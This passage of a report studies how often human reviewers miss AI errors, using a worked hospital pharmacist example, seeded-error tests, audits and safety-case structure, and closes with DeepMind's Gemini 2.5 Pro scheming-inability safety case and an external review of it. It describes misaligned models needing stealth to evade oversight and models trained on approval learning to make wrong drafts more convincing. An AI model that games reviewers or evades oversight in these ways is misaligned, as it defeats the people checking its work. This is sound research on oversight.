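Suppose first that the pharmacist always catches some kinds of error and never catches others. The developer trains the AI on the signed orders until it no longer makes any of the errors the pharmacist corrected. The AI then produces 65 wrong drafts instead of 200, an apparent improvement of about two thirds. The pharmacist approves all 65, the same number as before the training, so patients are no better off. The miss probability has risen from 32.5% to 100%, although the pharmacist is no worse at catching errors.

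If misses are partly a matter of luck, training does help. Suppose it removes errors at the same rate the pharmacist catches them, 95% on easy orders and 45% on hard ones. That leaves 4.5 wrong drafts on easy orders and 60.5 on hard ones. If the pharmacist still catches the same shares, about 34 wrong orders pass instead of 65. Harm falls by nearly half, but q rises to about 52% because the remaining errors are mostly on hard orders.

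Both examples assume that the AI changes only by making fewer errors. A model trained to win approval may also learn to make its drafts more convincing, for instance by always including a plausible reason for the dose. That would raise q for any errors that remain.

Having several people label each case is a common precaution, but it can make some errors more likely to be missed. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that labellers missed more targets when targets were rare, and so did their combined answers. Combining answers generally reduced errors, but it did not reduce misses when only 10% of the images contained a target. If three reviewers each independently miss a certain kind of error 60% of the time, the majority misses it about 65% of the time.

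The loop advances one step each time the developer retrains the model. To break it, the developer needs training data with some source of truth other than approval, such as what later happened to the patient, or a sample of orders that another pharmacist wrote without seeing the draft. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes correcting single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which someone watches the system over time and decides when to retrain it. Training on approvals lets the correction of single outputs substitute for systemic oversight.

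### Slow review in nuclear regulation

Most of the experiments on attention involve decisions that take seconds or minutes. Regulators may spend months on a technical review, and the extra time might protect them. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) considers this possibility for nuclear regulators who use AI to summarise submissions, check them against requirements or flag anomalies.

Stein accepts that slow review puts reviewers under less pressure to rely on quick judgments, gives several layers of staff a chance to catch what an earlier one missed, and forces people to engage with the evidence by making them justify decisions in writing. But a reviewer who has used a reliable AI for two years may come to treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. Long, dense submissions make it tempting to let the AI do the reading. People lose practice at manual review,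 and staff at each layer may assume that another layer has checked the AI's work. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag.

A plainly unreliable AI wouldn't cause this trouble, because the regulator would stop using it. Stein thinks an AI good enough for people to trust is more dangerous. He says the important question is whether anyone will catch its errors, which concerns q rather than p in the hospital's notation.

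Habituation is the least certain part of Stein's argument. Stein concedes that there is little direct evidence from nuclear regulation, where such tools are still new, and much of the support comes from faster-paced work in medicine and aviation. The case against the supposed protections is stronger. Three layers of reviewers who all start from the same AI summary share a common cause of failure, however long each takes. A written justification offers no protection if the reviewer copies it from the AI. Stein recommends independent verification and periodic exercises in which staff review a submission by hand, which would also slow the loss of skill.

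### Reviewers who learn where the model fails

Working with an AI can also lower q. A pharmacist who has corrected 135 drafts may notice that more than a third of them were for hard orders, although only a tenth of all orders are hard, and start spending more time on hard orders. Wharton reports that oversight takes less effort when an AI's strengths and weaknesses are predictable, because people can concentrate on the tasks it does poorly.

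Suppose the pharmacist shifts time from easy orders to hard ones, without working extra hours. Their error rate falls from 55% to 25% on hard orders and rises from 5% to 20% on easy ones. With the old AI, about 46 wrong orders pass instead of 65, and q drops from 32.5% to about 23%.

The software company shows some signs of this kind of adjustment. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. The labelled changes may have been harder in ways the study couldn't measure, but reviewers were evidently not approving them all without scrutiny.

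People may not learn the right lesson from experience with an AI. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) found that people expect AI to struggle with whatever people find hard. In its laboratory experiments, ChatGPT's performance on mathematical tasks was unrelated to how hard people found them, yet participants still used human difficulty to predict it, even after seeing many examples of its performance. A pharmacist with this belief would watch the hard orders closely whatever the AI's weaknesses were, which happens to be the right approach for the hospital's original AI.

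The pattern in a model's errors also gets harder to learn as models improve. At p = 0.2%, with q still at 32.5%, the pharmacist would catch only 13 or 14 errors in 10,000 orders and so have few examples to learn from.

After a model update, habits the reviewer learned from the old model can let more errors through. Suppose the hospital switches to the AI that was excellent on hard orders but unreliable on easy ones, with 297 wrong drafts on easy orders and 3 on hard ones. With the pharmacist's original habits, about 17 wrong orders would pass. If the pharmacist keeps concentrating on the hard orders, about 60 would pass.

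## Measuring and improving the reviewer's catch rate

To calculate q, the hospital needs to count the wrong drafts that nobody noticed, and it can't get that count from its log. It can plant errors in the pharmacist's queue or pay someone to recheck orders after approval, but both take a lot of work. It could instead use how often the pharmacist overrides the AI or how long each decision takes, which are easy to collect but also easy to misread.

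### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a wrong draft that the hospital deliberately puts in the pharmacist's queue. The software blocks it from reaching a patient, even if the pharmacist approves it. The share of seeded errors that the pharmacist approves estimates q for errors of that kind.

Suppose the pharmacist catches all of n seeded errors. If the catches are independent, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − q)ⁿ. The hospital can rule out, at 95% confidence, any value of q that would make a perfect score less than 5% likely. With 59 seeded errors and no misses, it can claim that q is at most 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. With 29, it can claim at most 10%. If the pharmacist misses one, the hospital needs 93 seeded errors to claim at most 5% and 46 to claim at most 10%.

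A good pharmacist can easily fail such a test. One with a true q of 2% has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 seeded errors. The hospital should therefore decide in advance how many errors to seed and how many misses to allow, or it may be tempted to keep testing until the result looks good.

Each class of error needs its own test, because catching 59 wrong doses doesn't show that the pharmacist would notice an allergy. Five classes require 295 seeded errors, or 450 if the hospital wants 95% confidence that all five limits hold at once.

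Pooling the results of several reviewers saves work but can hide a weak reviewer. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms and found between 63% and 97% of the cancers. The set included only about 30 cancers, so chance could account for much of that range, though probably not for the lowest score.

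Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, seeded the real clinical queue of 14 radiologists with 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, using invented names and record numbers. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. The 30% miss rate mentioned earlier for specialists in the clinic comes from these 50 cancers, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 18% to 45%.

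The 12% miss rate for the same cancers comes from a later laboratory session in which six of the radiologists knew they were in a study and half the cases had cancer. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from knowing about the test and how much from cancer being common, but an announced test full of wrong orders would probably make the hospital's q look too low. The hospital can tell its pharmacists that it plants errors without telling them when.

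### Errors that look planted

Many airports continually test their baggage screeners with seeded errors. Software adds recorded images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of passengers' belongings, and screeners who find too few must retrain. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images from an airport with an average hit rate of 88%. The screeners judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

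If screeners caught all of those images because they looked wrong, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones, so their q for realistic threats would be 18% rather than the apparent 12%. The true gap may well be smaller, since the screeners thought only 14% of the images looked artificial overall.

Seeded errors can also be too obvious or of the wrong kind. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on errors planted in scientific papers and found that nearly all the systems caught more errors as the errors became more blatant. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The seven that every AI reviewer missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Human reviewers may miss different errors than AI reviewers do, but a hospital that plants only wrong doses can't learn how often its pharmacist notices a missing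 drug.

The AI's own mistakes make the most realistic seeds, but the ones the pharmacist has already caught are a biased sample because they are easier to catch. The hospital could instead collect mistakes by running the AI on old cases for which a panel has worked out the right order without seeing a draft. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends mixing the model's own errors with independently planted ones and adding matched examples without errors. The error-free examples also let the hospital measure s. The paper also recommends changing the set regularly so that nobody can learn it.

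Seeding can change the miss rate it is meant to measure, because known targets help people find similar ones. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, adding known targets raised the share of rare letters that people found from 68.0% to 75.6%. The miss rate q measured during seeding may therefore be lower than the rate without seeding. If the hospital seeds only wrong doses, the pharmacist may get better at catching wrong doses but not other errors.

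### Matching the mix of errors

The mix of errors in a trial may differ from the mix the AI produces. The hospital can correct for this by measuring q for each class and taking a weighted average, much as the class-by-class formula does for system failure. But q applies only to wrong drafts, so each class's weight must be its share of the AI's errors, not its share of all orders.

The pharmacist who worked without seeing the draft missed 5% of errors on easy orders and 55% on hard ones, so the overall q depends heavily on how the errors are split between easy and hard orders.

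| Source of the errors | Share on easy orders | Share on hard orders | Overall q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds spread evenly over all orders | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Trial with equal numbers of each | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| The AI's own errors | 45% | 55% | 32.5% |
| The AI's own errors after the transplant ward opens | 27% | 73% | 41.7% |

A hospital that had only the result in the first row might conclude that the reviewer and the AI fail independently.

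Reweighting corrects only the mix of classes. It assumes that the pharmacist misses the same share of each class in the trial as at work, and the radiologists' results show that this assumption can be badly wrong even when the cases are identical.

### Rechecking approved orders

In a later audit, someone rechecks a random sample of approved orders. Suppose the pharmacist misses 32.5% of wrong drafts (q = 32.5%) and changes 1% of right ones. About 9,770 drafts then go out as the AI wrote them, and 65 of these are wrong. The audit estimates the share of approved orders that are wrong, about 0.7% here. To get q, the hospital has to estimate the number of missed errors and divide it by the total number of wrong drafts, caught and missed.

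If the auditor finds seven wrong orders in a sample of 1,000, the hospital can estimate that about 68 got through in total. The pharmacist caught another 135, so the estimate of q is about a third. Because seven is a small count, the 95% interval for q is wide, from about 17% to 51%.

Auditors also make mistakes, often on the same orders as the first pharmacist. Nearly all of the 65 missed errors are on hard orders. Another pharmacist with the same error rates, working without the draft, would recognise only about 32 of them, so the hospital would estimate q at 19%. Knowing what happened to the patient afterwards would help the auditor, because the first pharmacist didn't have that information.

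In the London hospital study *The incidence and severity of errors in pharmacist-written discharge medication orders*, trainee pharmacists checked 4,258 orders that pharmacists had written, and a senior pharmacist confirmed ten errors, a rate of 0.2%. The senior pharmacist's check removed false alarms but couldn't catch errors that the trainees had missed, so the true rate may be higher.

Some defects take months to find. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record what kind of human review each output received, which defects appeared later, how severe they were and how long they took to find. Without data on how long defects take to find, a company could think its recent outputs are better when it just hasn't found their defects yet.

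### Override rates and decision times

The override rate is the share of drafts that the reviewer changes or rejects. A rate near zero could mean that the model makes almost no errors, or that the reviewer approves drafts without reading them.

A higher override rate can also mislead. In the hospital, the pharmacist corrects 135 wrong drafts and changes 98 right ones, an override rate of 2.3%. Someone who rejected 2.3% of drafts at random would have the same override rate but a q of nearly 98%.

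The override rate is more useful if the hospital knows the AI's error rate, p, from another source. Every catch is an override, so the catch rate can't exceed the override rate divided by p. If the AI errs on 2% of orders and the pharmacist overrides only 0.5%, the pharmacist catches at most a quarter of the errors, and the miss rate, q, is at least 75%. Because this calculation gives only an upper limit on the catch rate, it can show that a check is bad but not that it is good.

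*A Methodological Assessment of Pharmacist Therapeutic Intervention Documentation*, a study of a hospital in Jeddah, confuses overrides with errors. Pharmacists made 14,144 interventions on about 155,649 doctors' orders, and the study reports the resulting 9.1% as the prevalence of ordering errors. If every intervention was justified but the pharmacists missed a third of the errors, the true prevalence was 13.6%.

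Researchers who study people's reliance on AI face a related problem. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines "overreliance" as the share of the AI's wrong decisions that the person matched, which equals q when there are only two possible answers. But as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, we can't infer reliance when the person's first decision already agreed with the AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw only the AI's label got 66% of the questions wrong that the AI got wrong, and paid online workers got 75.5% wrong. People who saw no suggestion also got some of these questions wrong, though significantly less often.

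Decision time shows whether a check was possible. If opening the lab results takes ten seconds, an approval after three seconds didn't involve them. A long decision is weaker evidence that a check took place, because the pharmacist may have been answering the phone. Even extra effort may not help much. In the first experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people who knew that the researchers had added many extra targets took 22.8 seconds on average to decide that an image contained none, compared with 13.5 seconds in the usual arrangement. The experiment gave only weak evidence that they became better at telling targets from other images.

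### An experiment with the checkpoints removed

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested human checkpoints by removing them from an AI system that carries out social science research, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. In the full version, a person must approve the question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the final paper. Deterministic code, which always gives the same result from the same data, prepares the data and runs the statistics. Without these two safeguards, the AI writes its own code and moves between stages unattended. Three experts judged whether each run ended in a critical failure.

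| | Human checkpoints | No human checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic code | 0.20 (4 of 20 runs) | 0.35 (7 of 20 runs) |
| AI-written code | 0.45 (9 of 20 runs) | 0.70 (14 of 20 runs) |

The two safeguards together clearly helped. If they made no difference, a gap as large as 4 versus 14 failures would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The researchers' main experiment, with 100 runs per group, also found a large gap, with failure rates of 16% and 72%.

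The evidence for the checkpoints alone is much weaker. With deterministic code, removing them added three failures, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Across both rows, 13 of 40 runs failed with checkpoints and 21 of 40 failed without them, a difference of 20 percentage points with a 95% interval from about zero to 41. The researchers would have needed about 140 runs per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 35% to 20%.

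Removing both safeguards raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points, 10 more than the combined increase from removing each one separately (15 and 25 points). This might mean that each safeguard makes the other more effective. But the extra 10 points amount to two runs, the margin of error is about 40 points either way, and Zhu and colleagues call the result exploratory.

If the checkpoints had only stopped flawed papers, the failure rates would imply a q of 57% with deterministic code and 64% without. But these aren't proper estimates of q, because a person who rejects a poor question also changes what the AI does next. The failure rate excludes papers that a person refused to approve because of a flaw. That makes sense if the aim is to keep bad papers out, but it leaves no way to count sound papers that a person wrongly refused, so someone who refused everything would have a failure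 rate of zero.

The experts weren't told which version had produced each run, though a record ending in a person's refusal would have revealed it. All the runs used one AI model, and the researchers didn't record how long the people at the checkpoints spent or what they looked at. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for this combination of safeguards than for human approval in general.

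### Conditions for a useful review

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists seven conditions for effective oversight, each with an indicator that an organisation can monitor.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The ability to do the task unaided, with regular practice | Unaided catch rate on seeded errors |
| Time | More time than a competent reviewer takes | Median review time against the time available; length of the queue |
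| Information | The evidence and its source, the model's uncertainty, and the limits on what the model may do | Audit of decision records for missing fields |
| Judgement before verdict | A judgement on record before the model's recommendation appears | Share of decisions with such a record; disagreement rate |
| Vigilance | Exposure to varying reliability and seeded errors | Catch rate on seeded errors over time; override rate against the model's measured error rate |
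| Organisational independence | A position outside the team that builds or operates the model | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
| Authority to halt | A tested way to stop the system in time | Time to halt in exercises; log of drills |

Only the catch rates on seeded errors come close to measuring q. The others can show that a check is likely to fail, but a reviewer could meet every condition and still struggle with the same cases as the AI. The paper presents the list as a design argument and reports no experiment showing how much each condition lowers q.

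### Deciding before the draft appears

A pharmacist who records a decision before seeing the AI's answer can't anchor on that answer, and any disagreement becomes visible. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of design reduced overreliance. But it treats the order's effect on failures shared by the pharmacist and the AI as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

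People often give up their first answer when the AI's is different. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 81.8% of the trials where they had been least confident, and in 35.9% of those where they had been most confident. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people, and some of the switches were improvements. But if the hospital's pharmacist abandoned 36% of the 135 right answers they would have given alone, about 114 wrong orders would pass, which is no better than in the earlier example of automation bias.

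The hospital could require a colleague to settle all 1,070 disagreements, but the pharmacist would still have to write every order, so the hospital would lose most of the time the AI was supposed to save. It may be more practical to ask the pharmacist for a prior judgement only on hard orders and a random sample of the rest.

### Fewer orders and better evidence

Limiting the number of orders gives the pharmacist time to check each one. The evidence that this lowers q is mostly indirect. In *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a survey of Nebraska pharmacists, respondents attributed most errors and near misses to workloads that made them rush. *Pharmacist's interventions in factors contributing to medication errors reduces medication errors* reports that the share of patients with medication errors on a rehabilitation ward fell from 41% to 28% when the ward had two pharmacists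 instead of one. But those patients were managing their own medicines, and the study compared two periods, so other changes may have contributed.

A limit means hiring more pharmacists, delaying treatment or leaving some orders unchecked. If the hospital has time to check only a third of its orders, it should start with the hard ones. Checking all of those and using the remaining time on easy orders would catch about 72 of the 200 wrong drafts, compared with 45 if the hospital checked a random third.

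*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests that, at high volume, auditing a sample of actions may catch more errors than asking someone to approve each one. It restricts this suggestion to actions that have limited consequences and that the organisation can reverse, which would exclude giving a patient a drug, since nobody can undo that once the patient has taken it.

Even with enough time, a pharmacist can't catch an error that doesn't show in the draft. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* lists what pharmacists consider when verifying an order, including kidney function, weight, allergies and other medicines. If the screen shows only the drug and dose, the pharmacist has to look up the rest or guess.

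*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how lookups helped an AI reviewer check figures in company reports. The reviewer caught a third of the seeded errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. A person might search differently, but would face the same trade-off between time spent checking and errors missed. Nine lookups at three minutes each take 27 minutes, and the experiment treated a missed error as equivalent to 600 minutes, so checking everything was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. For a hospital with an error rate of 2% to justify the same checks, it would need to give a missed error more weight, as it surely would for a fatal dose.

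One of Zhu and colleagues' cases also shows why the reviewer needs the underlying evidence. The AI's early drafts played down a statistical test showing that the study's comparison groups had been diverging before the policy under evaluation. The deterministic code had recorded the test result, and the person at the final checkpoint refused to approve the paper. But even a reviewer with full access to the records may need someone to weigh the patient to catch a wrongly entered weight.

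### Practice and a second reviewer

The reason for regular practice without AI is the risk that reviewers will lose skills, not a measured fall in q. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* reports a randomised trial in which each pharmacist checked 100 medications without AI and 100 with it. A hospital could use a similar session for both practice and measurement if the two sets are equally difficult and the AI makes enough errors in the set checked with AI to estimate q.

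Practising on real patients could be dangerous. The hospital's pharmacist would make about 20 mistakes in 200 unaided orders, compared with about three when working with the AI under the earlier assumptions. Using old or invented cases avoids this risk, and the hospital pays only for the pharmacist's time.

Most of the 65 wrong orders that got past the first pharmacist are hard. If a second pharmacist has the same error rates on easy and hard orders as the first, and decides without seeing the draft or the first decision, about 33 of the 65 would remain. Assuming the second pharmacist errs on 10% of them would predict only 6 or 7, and even the moderate dependence that nuclear analysts assume by default for a second checker would predict only 15.

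*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites earlier work in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets. Its own experiments compared double reading with a single reader who also saw many known targets, at the same total workload. In the second, more realistic experiment, the known targets led people to find more real targets but also raise more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that people got better at telling targets from non-targets. The experiments were small, but they give a hospital little reason to replace a second reviewer with seeded errors.

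Different reviewers can still catch different errors. Litvak's best AI reviewer caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the AI systems together caught 93. But each extra reviewer can also add false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. In the hospital, a second pharmacist who wrongly changed 1% of the correct orders would introduce errors into another 97.

Checking every order twice would also roughly double the work. The hospital could instead send only the 1,000 hard orders to the second pharmacist. This would catch about 27 of the 32 errors that a full second check would, with a tenth of the extra work.

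## How written safety cases state and defend human review

A hospital that has measured q still has to decide where to put the number in its safety case. It can assume the pharmacist's check works, make a supported claim about the check, or use the check as a second line of argument in case the first is wrong.

### Three places for review in an argument

Suppose a hospital argues that its AI is safe because only 2% of its drafts are wrong and a pharmacist signs each one. The hospital measured the 2% but gives no evidence or argument about how well the pharmacist checks, so it only assumes that review works. A reader can test how much the case depends on that assumption by removing the pharmacist from the argument and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. If the hospital can tolerate only 50 wrong orders in every 10,000, the conclusion fails, because the AI alone produces 200.

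An assumption like this can hide what *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* calls nominal oversight, in which review formally exists but the reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to challenge the AI. A signature log can't reveal this problem. The paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common the problem is.

The authors could instead claim that the pharmacist misses at most 25% of the AI's wrong drafts. They then have to measure q, state which errors and wards the figure covers, and withdraw the claim if q gets worse. Habli and colleagues treat human oversight this way in the system-level part of their argument, alongside other risk controls such as redundancy and monitoring.

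If a safety case has two separate lines of argument, the first might be that the AI's accuracy and some automatic dose checks keep patients safe even without a pharmacist. The second would be that the pharmacist would protect patients even if the first line were wrong. This is the most demanding use of review, because the second line has to hold exactly when the first has failed. For example, an update might introduce a kind of error that nobody anticipated. If the hospital measured q on the old errors, it has no evidence about how many of the new ones the pharmacist would catch. Relying on the old figure would repeat the mistake of using u in place of q.

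### Two lines that share an assumption

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) separates two judgements that a safety case should deliver: how safe the system is, and how confident we can be in that assessment. The product p × q is part of the first judgement. Safety case writers add a second line of argument mainly to increase confidence in the assessment.

Suppose the hospital's authors see a 10% chance that each line is unsound. If their doubts about the two lines are unrelated, there is a 1% chance that both are unsound. But both lines assume that the patient records are accurate, and the authors see a 5% chance that the records are too unreliable for either line to hold. If the records are fine, each line still has about a 5.3% chance of failing for its own reasons, which adds about 0.3 percentage points to the chance that both fail. The total chance that both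 fail is then about 5.3%, so the second line roughly halves the doubt instead of cutting it to a tenth.

Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point about software components that separate teams build to do the same job. They conclude that using such components probably improves safety significantly but increases confidence less, because it is very hard to establish how much they help.

One remedy is to list the assumptions under each line and look for any that appear twice. In the hospital case, both lines might assume that the panel correctly judged which orders were right. If the panel wrongly accepts a bad order, that order is counted neither as an AI error nor as a pharmacist's miss, so both lines look stronger than they are.

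### Claims, arguments and evidence

Claims-argument-evidence notation makes shared assumptions easier to find. It draws a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Assurance 2.0, a stricter version that Bloomfield and Rushby developed, allows only five kinds of step between one level and the next:

- *Concretion* makes a vague claim precise. "Wrong orders seldom reach patients" becomes "at most 50 in every 10,000 drafts are wrong and lead to a wrong order".
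- *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts, such as one for easy orders and one for hard orders.
- *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as planted errors in place of real ones.
- *Calculation* works out one value from others, as when the hospital multiplies p by q.
- *Evidence incorporation* connects a piece of evidence to the claim that it directly supports.

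The smaller claims in each step should guarantee the larger one if they are all true. Often they do so only under some condition, which is stated as a side-claim. Splitting orders into easy and hard, for example, works only if every order belongs to one of the two groups.

Substitution is likely to be the hardest step for sign-off. The hospital measures how many planted errors the pharmacist misses, but it needs to know how many of the AI's real errors the pharmacist misses. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to cite a theory for getting "from something measured to something useful". That theory would have to explain why planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones.

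A defeater can apply to any part of the tree. The authors must either refute it with a separate argument or accept it as a residual risk. They can keep refuted defeaters on file so that later readers with the same doubt can see the answer. Critics who doubt more than one step can write a counter-case, a full argument for a contrary conclusion.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask that the authors be unable to conceive of any new information that would change their judgement. A general claim about the pharmacist would fail this test, because a model update is easy to conceive of and could change that judgement. The claim therefore has to name the AI version and the wards it covers.

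### A sample argument for the pharmacist

Suppose the hospital's main claim is that, with the current AI and wards, at most 50 in every 10,000 drafts are wrong and lead to a wrong order. This follows if p is at most 2% and q is at most 25%, because 25% of 2% is 50 in 10,000. The table gives an invented argument that q is at most 25%.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|---|
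| Information: the pharmacist can see enough to recognise a wrong draft | A study of past errors that checks whether something on the screen would have revealed each one | The AI and the pharmacist read the same record, so a wrong weight misleads both | A new records system, or an incident that someone traces to a wrong record |
| Competence: the pharmacist can write these orders without the AI | A yearly unaided test, with separate results for easy and hard orders | The test contained no transplant patients | A new ward, or a worse result on hard orders |
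| Time: the pharmacist has as long as a competent check takes | Timed checks, and queue records for every shift | The average hides busy nights | A 10% rise in orders per pharmacist |
| Authority: an objection stops the order | Drills in which a pharmacist rejects a draft that a senior doctor wants | Managers praise speed, so pharmacists keep quiet | A manager overrules a rejection, or sets new speed targets |
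| Miss probability: q is at most 25% | An unannounced test with 200 of the AI's own errors, of which the pharmacist misses no more than 39 | The AI now makes different errors from those in the test | A model update, or a change in the mix of orders |

Only the last row enters the calculation. The other four rows can't replace it, but they help justify the substitution, because a test result applies to ordinary work only if the pharmacist has the same advantages there as in the test. For example, if the hospital ran the test on a quiet afternoon, the result is weak evidence about the night shift.

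The limit of 39 misses gives the hospital 95% confidence that q is at most 25%. The pharmacist who shifted time from easy orders to hard ones met that target, with a q of about 23%, but would pass this test only about 15% of the time. To have a better chance of passing, the hospital would need a larger test, a better catch rate or a less ambitious claim.

If the hospital accepts the defeater about wrong weights as a residual risk, the pharmacist may have to catch a larger share of the other errors. Suppose 20 of the 200 wrong drafts come from wrong weights, the pharmacist misses all 20, and the test included no errors of this kind. The 25% limit then covers only the other 180 drafts and allows 45 misses, so up to 65 wrong orders could get through. To accept the 20 and keep its limit of 50, the hospital has to show that the pharmacist misses at most 30 of the other 180, or about 17%, and it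 might be easier to weigh the patients instead.

### Finding failures between the person and the machine

Authors who list the AI's possible mistakes and then the pharmacist's can miss failures that arise when information passes between them. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a way to look for these failures during design and illustrates it with an invented air traffic control system, in which an AI recommends changes to the runway schedule.

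An aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing, and the controller and the AI each work out where to fit it in. The controller can then use their own plan or accept the AI's. An incident in December 2023 inspired the example. A busy controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency.

The analyst first draws the work of the controller and the AI as two loops, each consisting of observing, making sense of the situation, deciding and acting. Each arrow between the loops marks an interaction, such as the controller looking at the AI's recommended landing sequence.

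For each interaction, the analyst asks standard questions about the AI's output. These cover how often it is wrong, whether its errors follow a pattern, and whether a small change in the input can change it a lot. They also cover whether performance declines gradually near the edge of the conditions the designers planned for, and whether people will use the output as the designers intended. For the landing sequence, Larwood and colleagues identify three possible failures: the sequence keeps changing, the controller can't understand it, or understanding it takes too long.

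The analyst then traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. An incomprehensible sequence might come from unusual data, or from an algorithm that rearranges everything after a small change. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the AI or accept its recommendations without understanding them. The second habit would raise q at a sign-off step. Possible remedies include training, a warning when the data are unusual, and monitoring for odd patterns of acceptance.

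Asking the same questions about the hospital reveals a new defeater. Suppose the AI revises its draft whenever a lab result arrives. The pharmacist checks one dose, the draft changes, and the pharmacist signs a dose that nobody has checked. The revised dose may be wrong, and even a pharmacist who did everything right would have approved it. A test with fixed drafts would never reveal this problem, but the hospital could prevent it by locking each draft when the pharmacist opens it.

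The method doesn't estimate how often any of these failures occurs. Larwood and colleagues don't claim that their questions are complete, and they haven't tested whether analysts who use them find more failures than other analysts do.

### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, reconstructs and challenges its argument. The safety case is about the model's inability to scheme, but it also depends on human oversight.

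DeepMind set out to show that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned (pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). DeepMind argues that a misaligned AI would need both stealth at the level of the most capable people and basic situational awareness (usable knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause such harm. Tests suggest that the model lacks both, though the argument only requires it to lack one.

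In DeepMind's safety case for Gemini, how stealthy a model must be to be dangerous depends on the quality of human oversight. One premise is that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar supervision would need to be as stealthy as those few. If oversight of AI is weaker than oversight of employees, a less stealthy model could do severe harm, and it would no longer be enough to show that Gemini is less stealthy than the best humans.

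DeepMind labelled its evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. So review was in practice an assumption made without argument, although the diagram presented it as a claim with evidence.

The case also contains two lines of argument, one about stealth and one about situational awareness, that share assumptions. DeepMind could in principle be wrong about stealth and still be right about situational awareness, but both lines rely mainly on tests of the model by itself, without all the tools, memory and other software it might have in use. Both also assume that the test results show the full extent of the model's abilities. The evidence overlaps within the situational awareness line too. Nine of its eleven tests measured much the same skill, so the reviewers counted only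 about three distinct tests.

DeepMind listed many of the weaknesses itself. Five of its defeaters concern oversight.

| DeepMind's own doubt | What the reviewers recommend |
|---|---|
| A model might have some other superhuman skill, such as writing code people can't understand, and so need less stealth | No specific recommendation |
| A model might act too fast for people to oversee | Assume that less stealth is needed, or make a stronger argument for oversight |
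| AI agents may have more opportunities to cause harm than people do | The same |
| Oversight may be weaker for AI than for people, especially if AI produces large amounts of code | Argue that it will be at least as strong |
| Commercial pressure may lead a developer to weaken oversight | Limit the case to settings with specific oversight mechanisms |

DeepMind called its defeaters important but still expected its safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months. According to the reviewers, DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. The case was therefore unfinished under Assurance 2.0.

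### The external review and its counter-case

Six people carried out the external review, each working about one day a week for three months. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then examined its scope, built their own model of the system, looked for ways the system could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Two of them each took one branch of the argument, listed its defeaters, and criticised the other's work. The team tried to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for support for it.

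The team also wrote three counter-cases, including one about human oversight. In it, they object that DeepMind never specified who reviews the model's work, who can stop it, or how quickly. They dispute that ordinary oversight reliably prevents severe harm, and they note that AI systems work faster than employees, produce more than people can realistically review, and may run as many copies with the same flaws. They expect companies to oversee AI less closely than DeepMind assumed, because close oversight costs money and people come to trust systems that usually work. They also list known weaknesses of reviewers, including automation bias, alert fatigue, and time pressure. If AI also helps build the tools that people use to oversee AI, oversight and the model may no longer fail independently.

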